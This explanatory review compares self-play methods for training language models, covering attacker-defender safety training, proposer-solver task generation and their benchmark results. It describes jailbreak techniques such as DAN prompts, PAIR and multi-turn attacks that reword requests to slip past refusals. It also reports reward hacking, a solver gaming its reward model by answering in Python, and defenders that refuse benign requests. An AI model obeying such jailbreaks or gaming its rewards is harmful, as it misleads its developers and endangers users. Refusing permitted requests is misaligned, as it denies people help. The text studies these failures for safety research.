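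In *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026), researchers plant misreadings of task instructions and test whether a self-improvement loop removes them. If the model also writes the program that produces the answer key, the key can agree perfectly with the program and still contain the misreading. Using other models as judges may not help, since the paper cites earlier evidence that wrong answers that fool one judge tend to fool judges from other model families.

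SPC is safer in this respect because its problems have known answers. Those answers could also be used to add more natural errors to the critic's training. Kirchner and colleagues included the original model's own mistakes in every round, since a known answer is enough to label a whole solution as wrong. Labelling a single step is harder because a wrong answer doesn't show where the reasoning failed. The solver's success rate can help locate the failure, but only on problems the solver can sometimes solve.

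## Attack and defence in safety training, with shared and separate weights

Developers use a judge in safety training, usually another language model that classifies prompts and replies, because a program can't check whether a reply would help someone do harm the way it can check a numerical answer. An attacker writes adversarial prompts, which reword a request to get past a model's refusals, and a defender answers them.

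Self-RedTeam uses one network for both attack and defence. Later systems give each role its own adapter or its own model, and most of their papers report safer defenders. The systems usually also change the reward or the training method, so it is hard to tell how much the separation helped.

### How Self-RedTeam rewards both roles

Self-RedTeam, the system in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, starts from WildJailbreak, a dataset of harmful and benign requests. Each round of training has four steps:

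1. Draw seed prompts, half of them harmful and half benign.
2. Have the network rewrite half of the seeds in the attacker role. A harmful seed should stay harmful but become harder to recognise, and a benign seed should look suspicious but stay innocent. The other seeds go to the defender unchanged.
3. Have the same network reply in the defender role.
4. Have WildGuard, a separate classifier, decide whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal.

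The defender's reward has two parts. One depends on whether the reply is harmful, and the other on whether the defender refused when it should have. The attacker gets the opposite of both. If each part is worth 1 point, the totals are:

| Prompt | Reply | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | 2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmless, but not a refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful | −2 | 2 |
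| Benign | Harmless answer | 2 | −2 |
| Benign | Refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Benign | Harmful | 0 | 0 |

The benign prompts discourage blanket refusal. If every prompt were harmful, a defender that refused everything would average 2 points, the maximum. With half the prompts benign, that defender averages 1, while one that refuses only the harmful prompts still averages 2.

Two other rewards do not depend on which role wins. Both roles earn a reward for following the required format, and the attacker earns one when WildGuard gives the rewritten prompt the same label as its seed. Without the second reward, the attacker could turn all its prompts into one kind, and the defender would no longer train on a balanced mix of harmful and benign prompts.

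Like SPIRAL, Self-RedTeam gives each role its own baseline, but it also divides by the standard deviation of that role's rewards. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss is worth −1, and the defender wins 95% of the time. The attacker's average reward is then −0.9, with a standard deviation of about 0.44. A successful attack therefore has an advantage of about 4.4, which is 19 times the size of a failed attack's advantage of about −0.23.

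### What the equilibrium theorem leaves open

Self-RedTeam's guarantee of safe answers at equilibrium depends on which answers the reward model classifies as safe. If the reward model misses some kind of harm, a defender at equilibrium can produce it without penalty, and the attacker gets no reward for finding it.

The theorem assumes that training reaches an equilibrium and that the two roles' rewards are strictly opposed. In the game the researchers trained, the rewards are not strictly opposed, because both roles can earn the format reward together. The researchers answer that extra terms like this one act as constraints on what each player may do, so the guarantee holds against any attacker that obeys them. However, training enforces these constraints only through penalties, so the result is an approximation even in theory.

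Wen, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *MAGIC* that when a defender varies its replies to a prompt, the equilibrium guarantees safety only on average. For example, if a helpful, safe answer to some prompt earns 0.5, an unsafe one earns −1, and the defender answers safely 80% of the time, it averages 0.2 on that prompt. An attacker that already holds the defender's average reward to 0 with other prompts has no reason to send this one, so the pair can be in equilibrium even though a fifth of the replies to it would be unsafe.

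The always-refuse equilibrium that La Malfa and colleagues describe arises in a similar way. Their attacker sends only malicious prompts. A refusal earns 0 on these prompts, and no safe reply earns more. A defender that refuses everything can't do better against this attacker, and the attacker can't push its reward below 0. An ideal defender, which refuses malicious prompts and helps with all others, earns the same reward against this attacker as one that refuses everything.

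To rule out both problems, Wen and colleagues use a stricter standard called subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires the defender's reply to be the best one for every prompt, including prompts the attacker never sends. An unsafe reply is never best if a refusal scores at least 0, and refusing a benign prompt is never best if a helpful answer earns more. But training only improves replies to prompts that come up, so the stricter standard defines a better outcome without making it easier to reach.

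The rewards that Self-RedTeam uses in training also rule out blanket refusal as an equilibrium, provided that the classifier labels prompts correctly. A defender that refuses everything earns 2 on harmful prompts and 0 on benign ones, so the attacker gains by sending benign prompts. The defender then gains by answering them. The refusal equilibrium is therefore more a flaw in the theorem's simplified payoff than in the training.

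Refusing everything is a more serious concern for designs without benign prompts. Wang and colleagues, whose single model also attacks and defends, trained on 5,000 harmful goals and replayed the past failures with the lowest rewards and the fewest earlier replays. Their judge gives its best safety score to a refusal or a safe redirection, so nothing in this reward discourages refusing everything. After training, six kinds of attack on Qwen2.5-7B succeeded at most 3% of the time, down from between 38.6% and 94.5%. A model with shared weights can therefore reach a very low attack success rate, but a model that refused every request would score at least as well on those attacks.

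### What self-play added to defence

The Self-RedTeam paper compares self-play with training the defender alone. The table shows how often adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak succeeded, and how often the trained models answered benign prompts written to look adversarial. Both methods included extra fine-tuning on ordinary conversations.

| Percentage | Attack success, untrained | Defender alone | Self-play | Benign answered, defender alone | Self-play |
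|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6 | 65.5 | 53.9 | 98.5 | 96.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4 | 56.6 | 48.9 | 99.2 | 97.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2 | 50.5 | 37.2 | 98.8 | 96.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 | 25.9 | 21.4 | 94.1 | 93.6 |

Self-play lowered attack success for every model but slightly increased refusals of benign prompts. The gains were clearest on WildJailbreak, which also supplied the seeds. On DAN, a collection of jailbreak prompts in which the user tells the model to drop its restrictions, self-play did no better than training the defender alone for any of these four models. At 14B, for example, attacks succeeded 10.6% of the time after self-play and 10.4% after training the defender alone.

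Without the extra fine-tuning, self-play reduced the success rate of attacks on the 14B model to 27.2%, but the model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of conversational quality, fell from 36.9 to 21.0. Training the defender alone had nearly the same effect, so the drop in quality came from optimising for safety rather than from the opposed roles. With the fine-tuning, the AlpacaEval 2 score recovered to 38.1, but the attack success rate rose to the 37.2% in the table.

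This comparison can't show that the attacker needs to adapt, because the defender trained alone saw only the original seed prompts, while the self-play defender also saw rewritten ones. Some of the difference could come from training on any adversarial prompts, including those from a fixed attacker.

Attacks that search for weaknesses in a particular model are a harder test, and judges other than WildGuard scored them. PAIR, which repeatedly revises a prompt after seeing the model's reply, succeeded against the 14B model 21.8% of the time before training and 10.8% after. X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over several turns of conversation, succeeded on 76% of the harmful goals before training and 66% after. The evidence of improvement therefore doesn't depend on WildGuard's scores alone, but the trained model is far from the theorem's perfectly safe defender.

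Self-play had a clearer effect on the attacker. The researchers also trained an attacker against a fixed defender, and GPT-4o sorted about 250 attacks from each attacker into 35 tactics. The attacker trained against the fixed defender used one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while the self-play attacker used no tactic in more than 29.8%.

The entropy of the tactics, H, summarises their spread and is higher when an attacker uses more tactics more evenly. The value 2ᴴ is the number of equally common tactics that would give the same entropy. It was 1.9 for the attacker trained against a fixed opponent and 4.6 under self-play. Like SPIRAL's results with fixed poker opponents, this supports training against an opponent that adapts, but it does not show whether the attacker and defender should share weights.

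### One adapter for each role

La Malfa and colleagues kept Self-RedTeam's role prompts, judge and opposed rewards, but froze the network and trained separate adapters for the attacker and defender. Each adapter increases the model's parameter count by about 1–3%. They expected separate adapters to remove the conflict between the roles' gradients and put more pressure on the defender.

The effect depended on the size of the model. Lower is better in each row:

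| Attack success (%) | 3B shared | 3B adapters | 7B shared | 7B adapters | 14B shared | 14B adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest, adversarial | 23.4 | 12.2 | 17.8 | 16.9 | 11.6 | 13.1 |
| WildJailbreak, adversarial | 88.5 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 75.6 | 66.1 | 70.6 |
| DAN | 60.3 | 32.0 | 42.3 | 38.3 | 46.7 | 44.6 |
| HarmBench, adversarial | 15.6 | 8.8 | 15.6 | 15.6 | 5.6 | 9.3 |

At 3B the adapter model did better than the shared model on every measure, and at 7B the results were mixed. At 14B the shared model did better on five of the seven measures of how the models handle harmful requests. On plain harmful prompts from WildGuardTest, the 14B adapter model was slightly worse than the untrained one, with attack success of 2.2% against 1.7%. A larger network may have more room to keep two roles apart under different prompts, which could explain the shift, but the experiment doesn't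 test this.

The columns differ in more than weight sharing. Self-RedTeam updates every weight in the network, while an adapter can make only restricted changes. The adapter runs also used higher learning rates and a much stronger penalty for departing from the original model. These differences could explain why the shared 3B model's average on reasoning tests fell from 74.5% to 67.1%, while the adapter model kept 73.8%. A run with one adapter serving both roles would separate the effect of sharing from the effect of using adapters. Some adapter runs also collapsed, and the model produced nonsense such as long rows of exclamation marks.

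### Cross-play between shared and separate attackers

La Malfa and colleagues then paired each method's attacker with the other method's defender on 100 harmful requests, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. The adapter attackers succeeded 17% of the time at 3B and 18% at 7B, compared with 6% for the shared-weight attackers at both sizes.

With only 100 requests, the sampling error is large. The standard error of a success rate p over n independent trials is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 3.8 points for 17% and 2.4 points for 6%. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 4.4 points. The 95% range is therefore roughly 2 to 20 points for the 11-point gap at 3B, and roughly 3 to 21 points for the 12-point gap at 7B. Chance alone is unlikely to explain either gap, but the size of the advantage is very uncertain.

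The two attackers also faced different defenders, with the adapter attacker playing against the shared-weight defender and the shared-weight attacker against the adapter defender. A gap between their results could mean that one attacker is stronger, one defender is weaker, or both. La Malfa and colleagues conclude that the shared-weight defender is "markedly more permissive", but these pairings alone can't establish that.

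They did run a fairer test of the attackers, using the untrained model as a common defender:

| Attack success (%) | Shared-weight attacker | Adapter attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, against the other method's defender | 6 | 17 |
| 3B, against the untrained model | 18 | 35 |
| 7B, against the other method's defender | 6 | 18 |
| 7B, against the untrained model | 9 | 24 |

Here the adapter attackers were clearly stronger, succeeding about twice as often at 3B and nearly three times as often at 7B. The 7B ratio is almost the same as in cross-play, so a stronger attacker could explain most of the cross-play gap even if the defenders did not differ.

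According to GPT-5.4's analysis of the transcripts, the shared attacker at 3B often wrote comments on how to revise a prompt instead of a revised prompt. At 7B it usually wrote coherent prompts, but they were short and easy to recognise. The adapter models' attacks were about four times as long as the shared attacker's at 3B and nearly three times as long at 7B.

The 7B results show little sign that a stronger attacker trains a better defender, though in theory it should. The adapter attacker was far stronger than the shared model's, yet the two defenders were equal on HarmBench, and the adapter defender was slightly worse on WildJailbreak. The adapter defender was much better on StrongREJECT, a set of plainly worded harmful requests, replying safely 64.4% of the time, compared with 37.1% for the shared model.

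### Separate models and partly opposed rewards

AdvGame uses two complete models and a reward that is not zero-sum. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) argue that a zero-sum reward makes the attacker's task too easy. They want the defender to answer a harmful request with a deflection, meaning safe information on a nearby subject. If the attacker earns the opposite of the defender's reward, it succeeds whenever the reply is a bad deflection. Gibberish is a bad deflection and also an unhelpful answer to a benign request, so the attacker could win by confusing the defender into writing nonsense. The defender would then learn little about harmful requests.

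Their solution is to swap the goals instead of reversing the sign. On a harmful request, the defender earns a reward for deflecting and the attacker earns one if the defender complies. On a benign request, the defender earns a reward for complying and the attacker earns one if it deflects. The illustrative rewards below are for a harmful request:

| Reply | Defender | Attacker, pure opposition | Attacker, swapped goals |
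|---|---|---|---|
| Deflection | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Compliance | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under pure opposition, the attacker gets as much reward when the defender replies with gibberish as when it complies. Neither player gets any reward for gibberish when the goals are swapped. Their rewards still conflict over whether the defender should deflect or comply, but both now require a coherent reply, so the reward is partly adversarial and partly cooperative.

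How far this criticism applies to Self-RedTeam depends on its classifier, WildGuard. If WildGuard labels gibberish as harmless and not a refusal, the attacker earns 0 for it on a harmful prompt, compared with −2 for a refusal and 2 for a harmful answer. The attacker would therefore have some incentive to elicit gibberish, but a stronger one to elicit harmful answers. With the same labels, gibberish on a benign prompt would earn the defender the full reward.

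Paulus and colleagues also object to sharing weights on principle. They argue that a model that can write harmful attacks when given the right prompt is necessarily unsafe as a defender. The argument is reasonable, because anyone who can reproduce the attacker's prompt might get the released model to write attacks. A developer with two models can release only the defender, and a developer using adapters can leave out the attacker's adapter.

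But the argument concerns only one ability, writing attacks, and doesn't show that the model will answer other harmful requests. Separating the weights also doesn't remove knowledge that the defender had before training. A direct test would be to give the released defender the attacker's role prompt and measure how often it complies.

### What caused AdvGame's gain

AdvGame differs from Self-RedTeam in several other ways. Its judge picks the better of two replies, because Paulus and colleagues expect language models to be more reliable at comparing replies than at scoring them. Training makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the other, a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). The attacker also learns from comparisons, in which a rewritten prompt that departs from its seed's meaning can never beat one that preserves it. The models that write the training examples use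 a running average of recent weights, so the examples change more gradually than the models being trained.

Paulus and colleagues removed some of these features one at a time. The table gives attack success for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Attack success (%) | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.3 |
| AdvGame with GRPO | 14.9 | 22.3 | 31.7 |
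| AdvGame with DPO and weight averaging | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| The same, with a fixed attacker | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| The same, with a point-wise judge | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| The same, without weight averaging | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

The fixed attacker learned to write in the correct format but not to become more effective. This barely worsened results on HarmBench, but attack success on WildJailbreak nearly doubled. Training against an attacker that improves therefore helps against some prompts.

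The judge and the weight averaging mattered far more. A point-wise judge, which scores each reply separately, tripled attack success on HarmBench. Rewards on validation prompts were better with this judge even though benchmark results were worse, which Paulus and colleagues interpret as reward hacking. Without weight averaging, attacks on HarmBench and WildJailbreak succeeded more often than they did against Self-RedTeam. That version still had separate models and swapped goals, so these two features alone are not enough to beat a shared network on those tests.

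None of these runs isolates the effect of weight sharing. The version trained with GRPO comes closest to Self-RedTeam, but it changes both the reward and the sharing, and it uses a different judge. Together, those changes could account for at most 1.9 of the 12.1 points between Self-RedTeam and the full system on HarmBench, and at most 18.8 of the 32.6 points on WildJailbreak. To find out what sharing contributes, researchers would have to run the full AdvGame method with a single network in both roles.

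The full system also did not outperform Self-RedTeam on every test. With Llama-3.1-8B, 42.0% of DAN attacks succeeded against it, compared with 32.3% against Self-RedTeam. It answered 69.9% of the benign prompts in WildJailbreak, down from 98.8% before training, though Self-RedTeam answered only 72.8%. It did much better against PAIR attacks, which succeeded 7.2% of the time on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 37.2% for Self-RedTeam.

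### Training in turns, and training the judge

MAGIC also uses two complete models, but gives them opposing safety rewards. Wen and colleagues repeatedly train the defender and attacker in turn, freezing each while the other trains. An ordinary safety-trained model often refuses to write attacks, so the attacker first learns from examples with reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied.

Their ablation gives a different picture of what an adapting attacker contributes:

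| Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Benign answered, WildJailbreak | Benign answered, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 70.1 | 99.2 | 94.0 |
| No attacker | 12.7 | 49.6 | 99.6 |
| Frozen attacker | 12.7 | 91.6 | 81.2 |
| Both models trained | 19.8 | 96.8 | 94.5 |

The defender trained with an adapting attacker was the easiest of the three trained defenders to attack, but it refused far fewer benign requests. The defender trained against a frozen attacker, for instance, refused almost a fifth of the questions in XSTest, which are safe but sound dangerous. In AdvGame, by contrast, training the attacker made the defender safer. Judged by attack success rate alone, the same design choice can therefore look harmful or helpful, depending on how readily the defender refuses.

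All the systems so far keep the judge fixed during training. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) trains the judge as a third role, arguing that a fixed judge can't provide reliable guidance for long. A judge that is trained could learn to detect attacks that fool its earlier version. But it is no longer an outside check, and without a training signal that keeps it accurate, it could end in the always-yes collapse that Dash and colleagues recorded.

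### One benchmark in four papers

Four of these papers tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and its Self-RedTeam version on adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak. Their results differ widely:

| Attack success (%), as measured by | Untrained | Self-RedTeam | Separate adapters or models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam's researchers | 86.4 | 48.9 | – |
| La Malfa and colleagues | 89.7 | 72.6 | 75.6 |
| Wen and colleagues | 70.1 | 44.2 | 19.8 |
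| Paulus and colleagues | 69.6 | 41.1 | 8.5 |

Results are comparable only within a row, because the papers used different judges and settings. Even within a row, the choice of judge can favour one method. Wen and colleagues used the classifier Qwen3Guard both to train MAGIC and to score the results, whereas Self-RedTeam was trained with WildGuard.

The two systems with large improvements also changed the training method. La Malfa and colleagues changed the least apart from whether the roles shared weights, and their separate adapters did slightly worse than the shared network on this benchmark.

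## Setting problems and solving them: from full opposition to partial cooperation

AdvGame gave up pure opposition partly because it let an attacker earn reward by making its opponent produce gibberish. The same problem is more serious when one role writes tasks for the other. A proposer writes a task, a solver attempts it several times, and both roles train on the results. If the tasks get harder as the solver improves, the model has an endless supply of practice without human-written problems. But a proposer rewarded for the solver's failures can earn that reward by writing tasks that nobody could solve.

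### Three rewards for the proposer

Let s be the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. The solver receives 1 for each success and 0 for each failure, so its average reward is s. A fully opposed proposer receives 1 − s. One alternative is to give the proposer 1 − s, but 0 if s is 0 or 1. Another is to give it 1 − 2|s − 0.5|, which is highest when the solver succeeds half the time.

| Proposer's reward | s = 0 | s = 0.25 | s = 0.5 | s = 1 |
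|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full opposition | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Opposition with cut-offs | 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Peak at one half | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Under full opposition, the proposer earns the maximum reward for a question with contradictory conditions or a string of random symbols, either of which is easier to write than a hard problem that has an answer. The solver learns nothing from these tasks because every attempt fails.

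The proposer's reward peaks when the solver's success rate, s, is 0.5, which makes the proposer partly a teacher. Both roles earn more reward as s rises from 0 to 0.5, and their interests conflict only above that point. A group of attempts is also most likely to include both successes and failures when s is 0.5.

The reward with cut-offs looks almost as adversarial as 1 − s, but the proposer can't choose s exactly. If each of n attempts succeeds with probability p, the proposer's expected reward is:

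(1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ

The second term removes the reward for groups in which every attempt fails. The expected reward is highest when p is about 0.26 with eight attempts and about 0.17 with 16. If a task is harder than that, the proposer gains by making it easier.

Both alternatives still depend on how the loop decides that an attempt has succeeded. R-Zero, which trains on mathematics without an answer key, uses the peaked reward. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) points out that R-Zero counts an attempt as successful if it matches the solver's own most common answer. An ambiguous question that splits the solver's answers evenly can therefore earn as much reward as a difficult one.

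### Regret and unsolvable mazes

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) dealt with the same problem in mazes. An adversary network places the walls, the goal and the starting point, and an agent called the protagonist looks for the goal. If the adversary is rewarded only when the protagonist fails, it can wall off the goal.

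Their method, PAIRED, adds a second agent, the antagonist, which attempts the same maze. The adversary and the antagonist both earn the regret, and the protagonist earns its negative:

regret = antagonist's best score − protagonist's average score

Neither agent can score in an unsolvable maze, so the regret is 0. Suppose the protagonist fails two solvable mazes, and the antagonist scores 0.9 in the short one and 0.6 in the long one because slower solutions score less. The adversary earns more from the short maze, so it does best with the easiest maze that the protagonist still fails. Once the protagonist learns to solve that maze, the adversary has to find a harder one.

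Dennis and colleagues tested the protagonists in mazes that people had designed. In one called Labyrinth, protagonists trained with PAIRED reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for those trained against a fully opposed adversary and 0% for those trained on random layouts. In a harder maze, the PAIRED protagonists succeeded in 18% of trials and the others in none.

In PAIRED, the adversary and the antagonist still play a zero-sum game against the protagonist, but the players now compete over regret, which an impossible task can't increase. The method requires an extra network, and it gives the adversary no reward for a solvable maze that the protagonist and antagonist both fail.

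A single language model can estimate regret without an antagonist by using its best score on a task in place of the antagonist's score and its average score, s, in place of the protagonist's. The regret is then 1 − s if any attempt succeeds, because the best score is 1, and 0 if none does. This is the reward with cut-offs in the table.

### A challenger that earns reward for low scores

*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, from Meta, starts close to full opposition. One Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct model writes instructions as the challenger and answers them as the solver, while a separate reward model scores the answers. The challenger's reward is the negative of the solver's average score. A penalty on both roles for moving too far from the original model helps keep the challenger from writing meaningless text.

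The challenger's instructions became harder and then barely possible. After 500 iterations, for example, it asked how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones. After 1,000, it asked for a submarine that could dive to 100 metres using a 12-litre scuba tank. After 1,500, it asked for a new programming language, combining Python and Haskell, in under 1,000 characters. The solver warned that each of the last two tasks might be impossible, but still offered a design.

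In some experiments, play eventually degenerated into what the researchers call "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most instructions in Python, even when code was clearly unhelpful. The challenger lost reward whenever this trick worked, but it could respond only by changing the instruction, so opposition offers little protection against a trick that works on most instructions.

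The researchers' remedy was a quality score from a frozen copy of the original model. It awards up to seven points for qualities such as a clear instruction and a useful answer. If R is the solver's average score from the reward model and Q the average quality score, the rewards become:

solver's reward = R + Q

challenger's reward = −R + Q

The two roles' rewards now add up to 2Q instead of zero, so both roles gain from a sensible exchange. The researchers found that with this change they could continue training "effectively, indefinitely".

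The quality score's measured benefit was small. On AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions, self-play starting from the original model produced answers that beat the original's 40.1% of the time with opposed rewards and 40.6% with the quality score. A model already trained on the Alpaca instructions won 40.9% of comparisons before self-play. Opposed self-play lowered that to 40.0%, while self-play with the quality score raised it to 43.1%. These runs used a more reliable reward model than the one that favoured Python, so they don't measure how well the quality score prevents that failure.

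### Absolute Zero and tasks that a program can check

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, use a Python interpreter instead of a reward model. A single set of weights proposes and solves three kinds of task:

- **Deduction:** predict a program's output from its code and input.
- **Abduction:** find an input that produces a given output.
- **Induction:** write a program that fits examples of inputs and outputs.

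For deduction and abduction, the proposer writes a program and an input, and the interpreter runs the program to get the output. The program must run without errors, use no packages from a list of risky ones, and give the same output twice. These checks rule out meaningless tasks, and the reward with cut-offs discourages tasks that are valid but far too hard. Each role has a separate baseline for each kind of task, making six in all.

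Training started from a single program that returns its input unchanged. Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's average score on coding and mathematics tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4. Its mathematics average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although this training used only coding tasks.

Little of the improvement seems to come from the proposer's reward. With the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, the full method raised the average from 39.8 to 46.8. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, the average still reached 45.4. *CompassPlay* (2026) repeats this comparison with the coding model and reports that the proposer's reward raised the coding average by 1.9 points but lowered the mathematics average by 0.3, though the solver-only version had just one run. In both experiments, the proposer changed even without its own reward because it shared weights with the solver.

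### When the filter matters more than the reward

Absolute Zero combines a truth-based reward with a filter on tasks. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, varied the two separately. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base in both roles to predict the output of Python programs, and changed three settings:

- **Solver's reward:** a truth-checked solver earns 1 when its answer matches the interpreter's output. A self-agreeing solver earns the share of its 16 answers that match the one it gave.
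- **Proposer's reward:** this is always 1 − s. A truth-checked proposer measures s against the interpreter's output, and a self-checked proposer against the output that it claimed itself.
- **Filter:** when it is on, only programs that run and give the same output twice enter the training pool. When it is off, any readable task does.

They repeated the experiment in a toy language in which every accepted task has exactly one whole-number answer. The untrained model's accuracy was about 0.14 in Python and 0.53 in the toy language.

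| Proposer | Solver | Filter | Python | Toy language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-checked | Truth-checked | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Truth-checked | Self-agreeing | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Self-checked | Self-agreeing | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Truth-checked | Truth-checked | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Self-checked | Truth-checked | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Truth-checked | Self-agreeing | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Self-checked | Self-agreeing | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

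With the filter on, accuracy improved under every combination of rewards tested, even when neither reward used the truth. Every Python run collapsed without the filter. The proposer wrote programs whose output depended on random ordering or on how the computer displayed decimals, so the solver could learn little even from the truth-checked reward.

Pu and colleagues conclude that no reward is enough without the filter. That holds in Python, but in the toy language, which can't produce ambiguous outputs, the truth-checked solvers stayed near their starting accuracy without the filter, neither collapsing nor clearly learning.

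The filtered runs also weaken the case against full opposition, since training stayed stable even though their proposers earned 1 − s without cut-offs. It probably stayed stable because a program that passes the filter always has an answer, and because the loop screened tasks for difficulty. But late in one filtered run, fewer than 1% of proposed tasks qualified for training. Once the model had to rely on old tasks, learning slowed and then stopped.

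### How access to the truth can speed up a collapse

When a solver rewarded for agreeing with itself gives the same answer 16 times, every answer earns the full reward, right or wrong. Every advantage is zero, so nothing moves the solver away from a wrong answer. Without the filter, the gap between the solver's self-agreement and its true accuracy in Python reached about 1.0, the maximum, within roughly 200 steps.

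The collapse came sooner with a truth-checked proposer than with a self-checked one. Pu and colleagues attribute this to the truth-checked proposer writing cleaner, better-structured programs, which make it easier for the solver to reach agreement. The truth check affects which tasks the solver sees but not its reward, so nothing steers that agreement towards the correct answer.

The proposer has no incentive to stop the collapse. Its reward is 1 minus the solver's true success rate, so it earns the most when the solver agrees on wrong answers. Both roles then receive full reward while accuracy is zero. The proposer's reward looks adversarial because it opposes the solver's accuracy, but the solver is rewarded for agreement, so the result is accommodation.

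The explanation based on clean programs is less certain, because the same two rewards worked well with the filter on, and the filter also leaves only clean programs. In the toy language, the solver ended with higher accuracy under the truth-checked proposer (0.38) than under the self-checked one (0.18). The faster collapse may therefore depend on how clean and ambiguous programs mix in Python.

Pu and colleagues also let the filter admit a fraction of the tasks that it would normally reject, using the self-checked proposer and the self-agreeing solver:

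| Rejected tasks admitted | Accuracy on new Python tasks |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.674 |
| 5% | 0.668 |
| 20% | 0.651 |
| 40% | 0.004 |

The problem was visible earlier in the training data, where the gap between self-agreement and true accuracy had already risen from 0.16 to 0.44 with a 5% leak. Starting with a strict filter didn't prevent harm from a later leak. When the researchers admitted 5% of rejected tasks after 150 steps of strict filtering, accuracy at step 500 was 0.481, compared with 0.686 when the filter stayed strict throughout.

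Other systems build the filter into the proposer's reward. In *Explorer-Zero* (2026), the proposer gets no reward for a task whose completion can't be verified, and the solver never trains on that task. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* sets the proposer's reward to zero if an external optimisation program can't solve the problem.

### Valid bugs that programmers rarely write

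A valid task may still be poor training for real work. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) trained one Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct model to plant bugs in correct programs and to fix them. Unit tests, which run a program and check its results, provide an external check on both roles. A bug is valid if the program still runs but fails at least one test, and a fix succeeds if the program passes every test.

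The fixer attempts each bug four times. The generator earns 1 if one to three attempts succeed (25% to 75%), −0.2 if all or none do, and −1 if the bug is invalid. The generator therefore earns a positive reward exactly when the results are mixed, which is the only case in which the fixer can learn from them.

As training continued, the generator produced harder bugs and the fixer got better at repairing them. The fixer's performance on realistic bugs improved at first and then declined, most of all on bugs that people had written or edited. The tests can show that a change breaks a program, but not whether a programmer would make that mistake.

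To measure this drift, Choi and colleagues built a benchmark with four versions of each task. In one, people planted the bug. In another, people edited a language model's faulty program. The other two contain unedited errors from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct and gpt-oss-20b. The main results cover 127 tasks:

| Bugs fixed (%) | Untrained model | Fixer trained, generator frozen | Self-play | Anchored self-play |
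|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 58.3 | 58.3 | 63.7 | 65.0 |
| Human-edited | 30.8 | 30.7 | 31.5 | 37.0 |
| Qwen | 7.1 | 10.2 | 8.7 | 21.3 |
| gpt-oss | 7.0 | 12.6 | 12.6 | 21.3 |
| Average | 25.8 | 27.9 | 29.1 | 36.1 |

In these results, ordinary self-play did better on human bugs than the untrained model, although Choi and colleagues describe it as getting worse. The decline appears in other runs. In a separate comparison using the same model, self-play fixed only 31.7% of human bugs. Choi and colleagues don't explain why this is so far below 63.7%, though a later checkpoint could account for it. With a different model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B-Instruct, the rate on human bugs fell from 51.6% to 50.8%, a difference of about one bug out of 127.

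Their remedy anchors both roles to 900 reference bugs, drawn equally from the four sources but from different tasks:

1. In some training episodes, the fixer receives a reference bug instead of a generated one.
2. The generator earns extra reward when its edit resembles the five closest reference edits more than its recent edits have on average. A separate model, trained to represent code as numbers, measures the resemblance.

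The reference bugs and the resemblance reward worked much better together. Giving the fixer reference bugs without the resemblance reward raised the self-play average only from 29.1% to 29.5%, and the resemblance reward alone raised it to 30.9%. Using both raised it to 36.1%. Extra training data can't explain the whole gain, because the run with a frozen generator also used the reference bugs and reached only 27.9%.

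Most of the improvement was on the language models' errors. On human bugs, anchored self-play beat ordinary self-play by 1.3 points, or about two tasks. On DebugBench, a separate collection of bugs, anchored self-play fixed 60.3%, compared with 58.7% for ordinary self-play and 55.0% for the untrained model. The anchor therefore helps most with the kinds of bug it contains.

Choi and colleagues still found drift when they gave the generator and fixer separate weights. Ordinary self-play averaged 19.6% with separate weights and 20.9% with shared weights. They conclude that the drift comes from a reward based only on unit tests.

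### Rewarding useful practice

Drift also occurs when a program can check every solution perfectly. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained models to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each proof. They argue that over long runs, proposers learn to write artificially complicated problems that don't help the solver. To counter this, they give the same model a third role as a guide, which scores each problem for clarity and for relevance to theorems the solver hasn't yet proved. After 200 rounds, their 7-billion-parameter model solved more problems than a 671-billion-parameter model did with four attempts at each.

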